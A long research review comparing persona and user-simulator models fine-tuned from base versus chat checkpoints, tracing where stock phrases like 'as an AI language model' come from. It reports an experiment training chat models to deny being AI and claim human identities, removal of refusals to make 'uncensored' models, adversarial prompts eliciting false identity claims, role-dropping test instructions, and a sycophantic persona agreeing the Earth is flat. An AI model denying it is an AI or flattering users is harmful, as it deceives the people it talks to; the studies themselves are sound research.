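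They also note that the larger chat-start model did worse than the smaller one, and take this as another sign that better assistants make worse simulators. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models come from different releases, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3, and so differ in more than size. The other tests also don't follow the pattern. The 8B chat-start model clearly beat the 1B one at ending conversations and staying in role, scored slightly higher on human-likeness, and was within half a point of it on the rest.

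The chat-start models' perplexity also improved surprisingly little, given how much their behaviour changed. Overconfidence could explain this. If a model puts nearly all of its probability on a few tokens, its perplexity rises sharply whenever a real user writes something else, even if the messages it generates seem reasonable. This would fit the evidence from untuned checkpoints that chat training narrows a model's random choices. Whatever the cause, perplexity probably exaggerates the difference in how the two kinds of user model behave.

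### A larger experiment that found little difference

A later project, *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tried both starts with a different model family and found similar results. The researchers trained models to simulate people in many settings, including conversations with AI, social negotiations, role-play and psychology experiments. Their corpus combines 62 datasets with 21.4 million interactions, or about 10 billion tokens. Their main model, OSim-8B, started from Alibaba's base model Qwen3-8B-Base. They avoided chat models for the first and largest stage of training because they expected chat models to be verbose and agreeable.

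After this stage, OSim's perplexity on human turns was 4.95, compared with 8.38 for UserLM-8b. OSim had an advantage because the test text came from the same collection of datasets as its training data. The two models also differ in family and amount of training. Both started from base models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a base model or a chat model is the better starting point.

According to a footnote in the paper, models that started from the chat versions of Qwen3 instead reached similar perplexity and BLEU after the same training. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a model's reply shares with a person's actual reply. The footnote does not give the scores, but a gap like the one between 7.42 and 27.25 could hardly count as similar.

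The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues trained for 4,500 updates of 1,024 examples each, about 4.6 million examples in total. One pass through the data Naous and colleagues used for their user models takes only about 1,020 updates at the same batch size. In the worked example based on Ren's rule, further training gradually removed the gap between the two starts, and the same may have happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The model family could matter too, if Qwen3's base models already resemble its chat models more than Llama's do.

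Neither perplexity nor BLEU directly measures whether text reads like an assistant's, so models with similar scores could still differ in style. The OdysSim result mainly weakens the claim that starting from a chat model prevents a model from learning to predict human text.

The final version of OSim-8B also learned from models that started from a chat model. For each of 23 benchmarks, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a specialist from the chat version of Qwen3-8B. They then fine-tuned the base-start model on 58,702 of the specialists' best responses, which raised its average benchmark score from 41.1 to 64.6. Before this step, it scored lower than the chat version of Qwen3-8B, which averaged 48.3 without any of this training.

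OSim-8B, whose recipe uses both kinds of checkpoint, beat the best of four other specialised simulators, one of them UserLM-8b, on 22 of the 23 benchmarks. The specialists' responses may have passed on some of the chat model's habits, although the researchers had selected them for scoring well as simulations of people.

### A chat-start successor to UserLM

Microsoft researchers switched to a chat model for UserLM-2.0, the next version of UserLM. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) repeated the first study's supervised fine-tuning procedure on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then applied reinforcement learning.

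Even before reinforcement learning, the new model beat UserLM-8b on every measure in the main comparison except cost. Its Pangram score was 50.7, compared with 40.2 for UserLM-8b and 85.1 for real users. It ended 62.5% of its conversations, while UserLM-8b ended 37.5%.

This does not overturn the earlier result, because more than the starting checkpoint changed. The new model started from a newer Llama and was trained on a later version of WildChat, from which the researchers had removed conversations with only one user message. The test conversations came from this same dataset, which put UserLM-8b at a disadvantage because it had learned from the older version. Still, the comparison shows that these changes together can outweigh whatever a developer loses by starting from a chat model.

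The study also casts doubt on the detector as a measure of style. UserLM-8b scored 80.2 in the first study and 40.2 in this one, while the score for real users fell only from 90.2 to 85.1. The first study tested opening messages of at least 50 tokens. The second joined a simulated user's messages until they passed 100 words, and used a more recent version of Pangram. A simulator may be easier to detect from its later messages than from its first, and the updated detector may also be more accurate, but in either case a score of 80 did not mean that UserLM-8b was 80% of the way to writing like a person.

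Gul and colleagues trained a second kind of detector to check their results. For each simulator, they trained a small model to tell that simulator's conversations from real ones. The table compares the two kinds of detector on real users and on versions of the chat-start model. Both scores are averages that would be 100 if the detector classified all the text as human-written.

| Version of the chat-start model | Pangram | Detector trained on that simulator |
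|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with all rewards (UserLM-2.0) | 59.2 | 9.4 |
| Without the reward for sounding natural | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Without the rewards for covering the intent and ending properly | 78.8 | 2.7 |
| Real users | 85.1 | 96.4 |

In the second-to-last row, a model that started from a chat checkpoint comes within about 6 points of real users on Pangram, so a chat start does not firmly limit this score. But the specialised detector distinguished the same model from real users almost perfectly. The training had removed the features that Pangram detects but left, or perhaps created, other features that the specialised detector could use.

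The style gap found by Naous and colleagues has the same limitation. Pangram's developers trained it to recognise text by AI assistants, so it is a sensible way to detect an assistant's style, but it cannot measure how human a model's writing is in other respects. The base-start models may have had unnatural habits that it missed.

The successor study also offers some evidence that a model can revert to the assistant's role without starting from a chat model. Gul and colleagues say that switching from the user's role to the assistant's in the middle of a message is a common failure of simulators made by supervised fine-tuning. They test for this failure and two kinds of verbatim copying in a single quality check, which UserLM-8b passed in 47.6% of conversations and the new chat-start model in 75.9%. The combined score does not show how often either model switched roles, but Microsoft also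 warns in the model card that UserLM-8b occasionally slips out of its role. A base model's training data includes many dialogues in which an answer follows a question, so the model can switch to answering without any assistant training.

### Fictional characters

A chatbot user is a broad role with no name, biography or fixed personality. Results for this role may not apply to a specific character, such as a medieval innkeeper, who must keep the same identity and way of speaking. The closest evidence on characters comes from *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for role-playing stories in which scenes change and new characters arrive.

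The fine-tuning data contained 22,425 conversations, of which 12,525 came from 81 books and a language model wrote the rest. A character's message could mix speech with thoughts, actions and descriptions of the surroundings, each in its own kind of brackets. Each fine-tuned model then played through 100 new scenes for 20 turns each, and GPT-5-Chat scored the main character from 0 to 10 on twelve criteria, such as keeping to a manner of speaking and reacting to the setting.

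The chat models were Qwen 2.5 and the base models were Llama 3.1, so every comparison between starting points also compares model families. The Llama models appear as "Instruct" in one appendix but as base models in the main text and another appendix. Xu and colleagues also trained models on two older role-play datasets, Crab and CoSER, except that for Llama with CoSER they used a checkpoint its developers had already released.

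| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, chat start | Llama-3.1-8B, base start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.37 | – |
| Crab | 6.88 | 7.68 |
| CoSER | 8.15 | 8.32 |
| New data, book conversations only | 8.49 | 7.70 |
| New data, books and invented conversations | 8.72 | 8.89 |

The base start did better in three of the four comparisons, but much worse when the data came only from books, largely because it often broke the formatting rules. It scored 6.45 on that criterion, compared with 9.42 for the chat start. With the invented conversations, the base start's formatting score rose to 9.49. The chat model could already follow a format described in a prompt, whereas the base model had to learn this from the role-play data.

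The order also reversed for the largest models. After training on all of the new data, the 72B Qwen model scored 8.81 and the 70B Llama model scored 8.70. Neither starting point had a consistent advantage in these results.

There is also no clear sign that the chat-start model kept the assistant's style. The criterion for manner of speaking penalises drift into generic assistant-like language. The smaller chat-start model scored 8.28 on it and the base-start model scored 8.39, a difference of 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.1. However, GPT-5-Chat was the judge and had also helped to produce the training data, so it may have missed assistant-like writing that a human reader or a detector would pick up.

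Xu and colleagues also added assistant training to the base-start model. It had scored 3.52 on CharacterBench, a separate role-playing test, slightly below a CoSER model and further below a Crab model. The researchers suspected that their data lacked the general instructions that the CoSER and Crab datasets include, so they doubled the number of training examples by mixing in 22,425 from Tulu 3, an open dataset for training assistants. The CharacterBench score rose by 0.05, while the score on their own test fell from 8.89 to 8.80.

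Both changes are small, but Xu and colleagues recommend adding some general instruction data when starting from a base model. A developer who chose a base model to avoid the assistant would still be training on assistant replies. The researchers did not test whether the added examples made the characters sound more like assistants.

### Assistant style from a base start

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, measured how much assistant style a base model can pick up from its training data. They rewrote existing chatbot conversations so that the users had different backgrounds and ways of typing, then trained models to play the assistant rather than a character such as an innkeeper. Each version used the same starting checkpoint and user messages, and only the assistant replies differed.

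Other language models wrote these replies with no special instructions, with a description of the user, or with that description and a style of answering. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 conversations from each of these three conditions and compared the results with Meta's chat version.

| Model | Median reply length, in words | Replies with headings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 426 | 6.5% |
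| Fine-tuned on replies written without special instructions | 497 | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned on replies written with a description of the user | 195 | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuned on replies written with a description of the user and a style | 210 | 8.2% |

The same experiment with Apertus-8B, an open model from Switzerland, gave a similar pattern, with headings in 75.1%, 10.2% and 7.4% of replies. The models had learned to format replies like whichever models wrote their training data.

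The fine-tuned Llama models also adapted more to their users than Meta's chat version did. The correlation between the formality of a user's message and that of the reply was 0.18 for Meta's model and between 0.37 and 0.51 for the others. A judge model rated the third fine-tuned version above Meta's in 79.4% of comparisons, or 68.6% after correcting for length.

Meta's chat model never trained on the new conversations, so this comparison is not evidence for a base start, and Doan and colleagues treat it only as context. To isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, they would have had to fine-tune the chat model on the same data. But the differences among their own models cleanly measure the data's effect. When the models that wrote the replies had no special instructions, a base model trained on those replies used headings 11 times as often as Meta's chat model.

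## Where stock assistant phrases in persona models come from

Doan and colleagues found that a base model copies the headings in the replies it learns from. It can copy "as an AI language model" in the same way. When a persona model produces that phrase, the source could be the persona data, the pretraining text, or the chat training of the starting checkpoint.

### Phrases copied from ChatGPT

Open chat models from 2023 show how stock assistant phrases can spread through training data alone. Many developers fine-tuned a base model, often Meta's LLaMA, on answers from ChatGPT. Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that these models picked up ChatGPT's refusals, and their wording, along with its useful answers.

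His example comes from the training data of WizardLM, one such model. The prompt asks the model to imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer begins "As an AI assistant" and declines to help with espionage. A model trained on this pair learns to abandon a fictional role that the user has asked it to play.

Hartford removed as many refusals and biased answers as he could find from WizardLM's data. To do this, he adapted an existing script for cleaning the data of Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted to the website ShareGPT. He then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on the remaining data, following WizardLM's training procedure as closely as he could. The cleaned dataset has "unfiltered" in its name.

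If one of these LLaMA-based models still calls itself an AI language model, the phrase most likely came from the fine-tuning data. LLaMA had no chat training, and its pretraining corpus can have contained very little ChatGPT output, because Meta released the model less than three months after ChatGPT appeared.

Training the same base model on the original and the cleaned data is also a good test of whether the data are responsible for the stock phrases. Hartford does not report such a comparison. He compares his model only with ChatGPT, which refuses to write obscene insults, and says that his own is much more compliant. He gives no counts of stock phrases. The model card for a later version, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, adds that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs" and that cleaning the data therefore can't make a model truly uncensored.

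Deleting every exchange in which the teacher model mentioned being an AI may work less well for a persona that starts from a chat model. Under Ren's rule, a stock phrase loses probability when the training text has something else in its place, but the deletion may leave few questions about feelings or consciousness in the persona data. A chat model may therefore keep its strong habit of answering these questions as an AI, while a base model had only a weak habit to begin with. Replacing the deleted replies with answers in character would train against the habit directly.

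### How common the phrase is in training text

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and in two chat-training datasets. The Pile predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while Dolma contains some. Dolma is a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and the chat datasets come from OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning and preference stages. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens, with an ordinary phrase in the last row for comparison.

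| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Supervised fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The gap in raw counts is much smaller than the gap in rates. These rates imply roughly 730 occurrences of "as an AI language model" in Dolma and 1,700 in the supervised fine-tuning data, because Dolma is about 4,000 times as large. The preference figures are harder to interpret because preference data include rejected replies as well as preferred ones.

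The base version of OLMo 2 1B did not habitually use the phrase, although Šekrst had expected it to pick the phrase up from its pretraining text. She sampled 1,250 continuations from each checkpoint, using questions such as "Are you conscious?" in five contexts. At the end of pretraining, the model described itself as an AI in 1.8% of continuations. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 31.1%, and the later stages raised it only slightly more, to 33.8%.

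The base model could already write such lines for a character. Throughout pretraining, 74% of its first-person claims to be an AI came in response to prompts that began a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was just a question, it made such a claim 0.8% of the time.

In OLMo 2, the habit of using the phrase was nearly at full strength before preference training began, which contradicts a common explanation that blames reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Cant not use or rephrase As an ''AI language model''*, gives this explanation and suggests switching to DaVinci, a model with less of that training.

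However, the base model received plain text, while the chat models received the same prompts in their chat template. When Šekrst gave the chat models plain text too, their rates of AI self-description fell to between 5% and 7%. Most of this self-description therefore depended on the template's markers for the start of the assistant's turn.

Even with the template, the habit did not appear with every kind of request. The finished chat model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but when Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. A persona could likewise pass many creative tests and still produce the stock phrase when asked about its feelings.

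### Assistant text in newer base models

Newer corpora probably contain far more text by AI models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for their AI detectors' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

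How much AI-written text a base model is trained on depends on which pages its developer selects. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central websites and 27.5% of pages from the least central. From much of this text, a model probably learns an assistant's style rather than its identity, since a business that publishes AI-written advertising has no reason to leave "as an AI language model" in it. A base model can learn an assistant's self-introductions more directly from transcripts of chatbot conversations.

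Some recent base models claim to be other companies' assistants. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which company developed them. They used an automated tool to rewrite the prompts until the models contradicted their official identity. The table shows how often each model claimed to be another known model.

| Model | Base | Chat |
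|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

With a chat template, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B could hold a normal conversation and often called itself GPT. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training data included other models' outputs from the web. Chat training then taught the model its official name.

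These rates come from adversarial prompts, some with role-play or leading hints, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false claims. The base models may also have been more likely to go along with whatever a prompt implied. But the results show that starting from a recent base model doesn't guarantee a persona free of assistant identity.

*The Assistant Axis* found that steering the base version of Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant mostly produced helpful humans, whereas the same base model claimed to be another AI in 28.8% of Lee and colleagues' tests. The prompts probably explain the difference. A person can complete "My job is to", but asking which company developed the speaker implies that the speaker is a product.

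Stock assistant phrases can come from instruction data in a base model's pretraining as well as from web text. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most releases described as "base" include some instruction data. The company released two base checkpoints from one training run of a 400-billion-parameter model. Trinity-Large-Base has the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, while TrueBase stops at 10 trillion and has no instruction data. Instruction data typically enter in the second and third phases of pretraining, which TrueBase never reached, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*.

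TrueBase may still have learned from assistant writing, even without instruction data. Arcee AI reports that the 17-trillion-token dataset includes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it made by rephrasing existing material. The last two training phases contain only 7 trillion tokens, so if all the synthetic text was used, at least a trillion tokens of it came in the first phase, before the TrueBase checkpoint. Rephrased web pages and code may not include an assistant describing itself, but they could still carry an assistant's style.

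Pythia, which was pretrained on the Pile, is a cleaner control. Šekrst found only 62 first-person claims to be an AI in 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, and after reading them she judged them all accidental.

### What borrowed names reveal

Finished chat models sometimes claim the wrong identity without adversarial prompting. The survey *Some models don’t identify with their official name* asked 102 models simple questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. 38 of them identified themselves as a different model at least once, either in the answer or in the visible reasoning before it.

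DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another identity in 77% of its responses, often ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 39%, often Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only on Chinese prompts, where it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The survey excluded 25 other models because every available provider added hidden instructions that might have supplied a name.

A later sweep of 190 models used eight languages and sampled each question five times. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Counting the models that ever make this mistake therefore overstates how common it is.

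The sweep also measured whether a model kept claiming the same wrong name. When several Kimi models gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude, and OLMo's chat models consistently claimed to be ChatGPT. This consistency suggests that each model learned a particular assistant's identity. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones, which suggests that it has no stable identity.

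When a model consistently gives the same wrong name, its company may have trained it on another assistant's answers, but the name could also come from web text. One commenter on the first survey noted that a model with older pretraining data may call itself Siri or Alexa if it is fine-tuned as an assistant without being given a name. Such a model has learned to act as an AI assistant and gives a name it associates with that role.

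Neither survey tested persona-tuned models or compared base and chat checkpoints. They are mainly useful here for showing that the name in a stock phrase can be a clue to its source. If an innkeeper persona trained from Llama's chat model names OpenAI as its maker, the phrase is less likely to come from Meta's chat training than from the persona data or pretraining text. If it names Meta, the chat training becomes a more likely source, unless a Llama model wrote the persona data.

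### Training a chat model not to call itself an AI

A chat model's AI identity can largely disappear if training targets it directly. In May 2026, an experimenter used reinforcement learning to stop the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from identifying as AI, without specifying what they should be instead. Training used GRPO with LoRA adapters on about 200 prompts that probed the models' identity. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 on three criteria, which made up the reward:

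reward = 0.60 × avoiding AI self-reference + 0.20 × engagement + 0.20 × coherence of identity

Both models began to describe themselves as human. Mistral's persona was usually Maria, a Catholic woman who was an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. Her name and country of origin sometimes changed at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's output more random. Llama produced a wider range of personas, most of them outdoorsy, working-class Americans. When the prompt asked about an ordinary day, Llama consistently described the life of a park ranger called Emily.

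Both models denied being artificial when asked directly. When asked what they were if not human, Mistral claimed to be a house cat and Llama chose various wild animals. When told that they were not AIs and asked what sort of artificial being they were, Mistral insisted that it was Maria, but Llama claimed to be a cyborg and told a story about how it got its implant. Llama had learned to avoid calling itself an AI more thoroughly than it had learned to be a particular person.

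On 40 political and social questions, the original chat models avoided direct answers, while the trained versions gave clear opinions and leaned more progressive on most topics. None of the three criteria measured political views.

Commenters questioned whether these personas already existed in the models' weights before the training. One argued that training had favoured whatever GPT-5.4-mini rated most engaging, coherent and unlike an AI, and proposed a simpler pass-or-fail reward. The experimenter agreed that the engagement score partly explained why the answers read like autobiographies. Without that score, the models had converged on flat denials and evasive replies. The Maria persona also came from a single training run, so another run might have produced a different persona.

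The experiment shows that a developer can train AI self-reference out of a chat model, at least for questions like those used in training. It does not show that the result would hold under pressure. One commenter wanted to see how Maria would respond to a request for computer code, a task that might bring back the assistant persona. The experimenter did not train base models in the same way, so the results also can't show whether starting from one would have been easier.

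### Finding the source of a phrase

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on 20,000 example replies to create an innkeeper persona. In a test, 60 of 2,000 replies (3%) contain a stock assistant phrase. These numbers are invented, but the procedure would work for a real persona.

The developer should first read the 60 replies, because word searches produce errors. Šekrst's narrow search for "as an AI" and "language model" would miss "No, I'm just a computer". A hand check of 452 results flagged as AI self-descriptions also found 19 false positives, mostly because "model" had another meaning. In this example, all 60 replies are genuine and came from the 200 test questions about the innkeeper's feelings or nature, so the rate on those questions is 30%.

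Next, the developer searches the persona data and finds the phrase in 75 of the 20,000 replies, or about 0.4%. All 75 are answers to questions about feelings or nature. Only 250 of the training examples contain such questions, so the phrase appears in 30% of them. The finished persona also uses the phrase in 30% of its answers to similar questions, so the data could explain the whole 3% leak despite the phrase's lower overall rate there.

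For models whose full training data are public, the search can extend to pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for exact matches to a model's reply, usually in about 4.5 seconds. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes a case in which the tool traced a model's false claim about its knowledge cutoff to examples in the fine-tuning data.

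The tool normally retrieves up to ten documents for each matching passage, so it is better for finding examples than for measuring how common a phrase is. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the reply. A chat model might have used the phrase at the same rate without the 75 examples.

The developer can then ask the original base and chat models the same 200 questions, using the persona's chat template and a short description of the innkeeper. If the chat model often uses the phrase and the base model almost never does, the phrase plausibly comes from starting with the chat model. If the base model uses it too, pretraining text becomes a more likely source. These tests show how often each model uses the phrase before persona training, but not how much of that use would remain afterward.

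To measure that, the developer trains the persona four times, once for each combination of the two checkpoints and two versions of the data. In the second version, in-character answers replace the 75 replies that contain stock phrases, so the amount of training stays the same. The table shows how much the stock phrases would leak if they had only one source, followed by an invented result in which they have more than one.

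| Training run | Only persona data | Only chat start | Only pretraining text | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat start, original data | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Base start, original data | 3% | 0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| Chat start, corrected data | 0% | 3% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Base start, corrected data | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.1% |

In the example result, starting from the base model instead of the chat model lowers the leak by about 2 percentage points with either version of the data. Correcting the data lowers it by about 1 point from either start. The chat start therefore contributes about twice as much to the leak as the persona data, even though, based on the search, the data could have explained all of it. In real results, correcting the data may have a larger effect from one start than from the other, because the corrected answers also train the model not to use the phrase.

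The developer also needs enough replies to trust the differences. With 2,000 replies from each run, the gap between 3.0% and 1.9% is only a little over two standard errors. Sampling the 200 sensitive questions many times would measure the leak more precisely than adding ordinary small talk. Repeating each training run would show how much the results vary by chance.

The remaining 0.1% is two replies in 2,000. If a larger test confirmed that rate, pretraining would be the most likely source, and the developer could try a base model with different pretraining text. Arcee AI's two base checkpoints, TrueBase and Trinity-Large-Base, allow an unusually close comparison. The company lists downstream fine-tuning among TrueBase's intended uses, so a developer could train the innkeeper from each. If the innkeeper trained from Trinity-Large-Base used the phrase more often, that would suggest the later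 phases of pretraining had added it, although instruction data is not the only difference between those phases and the first.

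## Tests that push chat-tuned personas back towards the assistant

A persona may avoid stock assistant phrases in ordinary conversation but still revert to the assistant when a user tells it to stop pretending. Maiya and colleagues tested for this reversion in the eleven personas they trained into small Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models. In one test, they told each persona to drop its role. In another, they opened the conversation with a reply from the original assistant and checked whether the persona took over.

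### Two stages of character training

The first of the two training stages, distillation, uses DPO to train the small chat model towards the in-character answers of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and away from its own ordinary answers. This directly discourages the assistant's habits, whereas fine-tuning on in-character answers alone would do so only indirectly.

But DPO also ties the persona to the chat model. The loss for one pair of answers is

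loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), β is a constant (0.1 here), and Δ is an answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the starting model. The loss rewards a shift from the starting checkpoint towards the preferred answer, but the reward fades as the shift grows. Maiya and colleagues also penalised large changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. Both features limit how far the persona can move from the assistant. With the same recipe, a persona trained from a base model would stay closer to the base model instead.

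The second stage, introspection, used the distilled model's reflections and conversations with itself as training data. For the reflections, the model responded to ten requests, such as one to write a letter to an earlier version of itself. The model's instructions included the persona's statements while it wrote, but the researchers removed those statements before training so that the model would adopt the character by default.

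Examples in the paper suggest that distillation leaves some of the original model's habits in place. Llama's haiku tend to be about winter, twilight or moonlight. After distillation, the humorous persona still wrote about snowflakes and winter. It compared its thoughts to popcorn only after introspection training.

Introspection training also made the sarcastic persona talk more about being an AI. When a user asked what it liked to discuss with humans, the distilled version joked about cats that wake their owners at 4 a.m., while the final version mocked the idea that code running on servers could have favourite topics. The introspection data probably encouraged this, because the instructions described the speaker as an AI system and several of the ten requests were about its training. This suits a sarcastic AI, but the same procedure would be a poor way to train a human character, such as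 a medieval innkeeper.

### Instructions to drop the role

For the first test, the researchers took 500 prompts from a dataset they had not used in training. Each model answered the prompts as written, then again with each of eight instructions added. One instruction was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Others told the model to answer as it normally would, to be neutral, or to write like a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

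Maiya and colleagues scored the replies with a small classifier, trained on the normal answers to identify which of the eleven personas had written each one. They counted a persona as persisting if the classifier could still recognise it after an instruction to drop the role. They compared personas from the two training stages with personas created by a system prompt and by steering the network's activity.

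Prompted personas often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steered personas stayed in character much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personas were the easiest to recognise on average, and adding introspection to distillation gave better results than distillation alone. The researchers plot these scores without listing them, but they give figures for a related comparison, in which a judge model chose the more coherent of two in-character replies to the original prompts. The table shows how often the judge preferred the fully trained persona.

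| Fully trained persona compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered persona | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Persona after distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also supplied the in-character training answers, so it may have favoured personas that learned from it. This is less of a concern for the last row, because both versions learned from GLM.

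A request to ignore earlier instructions about style cancels a prompted persona, which exists only because of an instruction. The test is therefore harder on prompted personas than on trained ones, which have no such instruction to ignore.

The eight instructions also test two things. About half are requests for the model's natural or usual manner, which a persona that has become the default can obey without changing. The others are requests for a neutral style or an assistant's style, so a persona can stay in character only by disobeying. A high average score therefore partly reflects a failure to follow requests about style. That failure would be welcome in a game villain but less so in a product whose users may want a plain answer.

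The classifier had no category for the ordinary assistant, so it had to assign every reply to one of the eleven personas. Some of these, such as the loving and mathematical ones, may resemble a normal chat model. A low score shows that a persona became hard to recognise, but is not enough to show that the assistant replaced it.

### Starting with an assistant's reply

In the second test, the original chat model answered the user's first message. The user then said "Tell me more," and the persona-tuned model wrote the next reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for that reply. A higher score means the classifier recognised the persona better.

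| F1 score for the second reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

An assistant-style first reply makes an assistant-style second reply more likely, because a language model predicts each reply from the text before it. In most conversations, the same speaker writes all the replies on one side, so the style of the first is strong evidence about the style of the second. The request to "tell me more" strengthens this effect because the second reply is then meant to continue the first.

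A simplified model treats each reply as coming from either the persona or the assistant:

odds of persona after the first reply = odds before × (probability of that reply from the persona / probability of that reply from the assistant)

Suppose one trained model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the persona and another with odds of 999 to 1. They would be hard to tell apart in ordinary use, since they stay in character 99% and 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the first reply is one that the assistant would be 40 times as likely to give as the persona. The chance that the second reply is in character falls to 71% in the first model but only to 96% in the second. A pressure test can therefore reveal a residual assistant prior that would almost never show in normal conversation.

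Both rows of results come from the same chat checkpoints, so the improvement must come from the additional training. Reversion after a weak training recipe is therefore not an inevitable result of starting from a chat model. Qwen's final score of 0.86 is the lowest of the three, so it may still revert more than the other two models, although some of its remaining errors may be confusion between similar personas.

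It is less clear which part of introspection helped. Distillation used single exchanges, so it never trained the models to stay in character for a second reply. Introspection added both reflections and ten-turn conversations, and its roughly 8 million tokens more than doubled the amount of training. Maiya and colleagues did not compare introspection with an equal amount of extra distillation or with ordinary conversations in character.

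### The missing base-model start

None of the eleven personas started from a base model, so these tests cannot show how much of the reversion comes from chat training. To find out, researchers could train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the data already produced for the chat version, then give both personas the same opening reply from the original chat model.

The result is hard to predict. Starting from a base model should help the persona, because there is no assistant default to overcome, but an assistant's opening words might still strongly influence the reply, as a few inserted words did in the *Nudging* experiments.

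Only one experiment so far has cleanly compared personas fine-tuned from a base model with personas fine-tuned from a chat model. It tested the user simulators of Naous and colleagues, and found that those built from a chat model did not revert to the assistant any more than those built from a base model. However, the test used only one polite request for help.

All eleven personas are also AI assistants with unusual manners. In the first test, one instruction is to respond in a way that is true to the model's "real identity". A sarcastic assistant can answer as an AI and remain sarcastic, but a model playing an innkeeper should insist that it is an innkeeper, even though chat training taught it that it is an AI. The tests measure whether a manner survives, so they may underestimate how easily a model would drop a human character's identity.

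### Different starting models

When a study has no persona trained from a base model, differences between chat models offer some indirect evidence about how much the starting checkpoint matters. Maiya and colleagues measured each model's preferences among about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". They repeatedly told the model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and a judge model inferred the choice from the reply. They used these choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating used for chess players.

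The average rank correlation between the three models' trait scores rose from 0.44 before character training to 0.87 after they all learned the loving persona. The training had largely overridden their original differences, at least on this measure.

Larger models may keep more of their original character. In *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, a blogger used the recipe to train a sycophantic persona into the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Trait scores before and after training had a rank correlation of 0.42 for the 8B model and 0.70 for the 70B. When users claimed the Earth was flat, the 8B model agreed, while the 70B praised their curiosity but corrected them.

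The evidence is limited because the experiment used one persona and only 2,000 comparisons per model, so each trait appeared about 28 times. The two models also come from different releases, and the same recipe may train a larger model less thoroughly. If the pattern holds, though, results from small models would understate how much of the assistant remains in larger ones.

The model family can also matter. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to be cautious with money and other resources. They aimed for a specific degree of caution, at which a coin flip for $100 is worth about as much as a guaranteed $38. Each model answered open-ended questions about decisions and learned to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself whose prompt described the cautious character. Dhoot and colleagues call the original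 models "base", but they follow system prompts readily, so they are almost certainly chat models.

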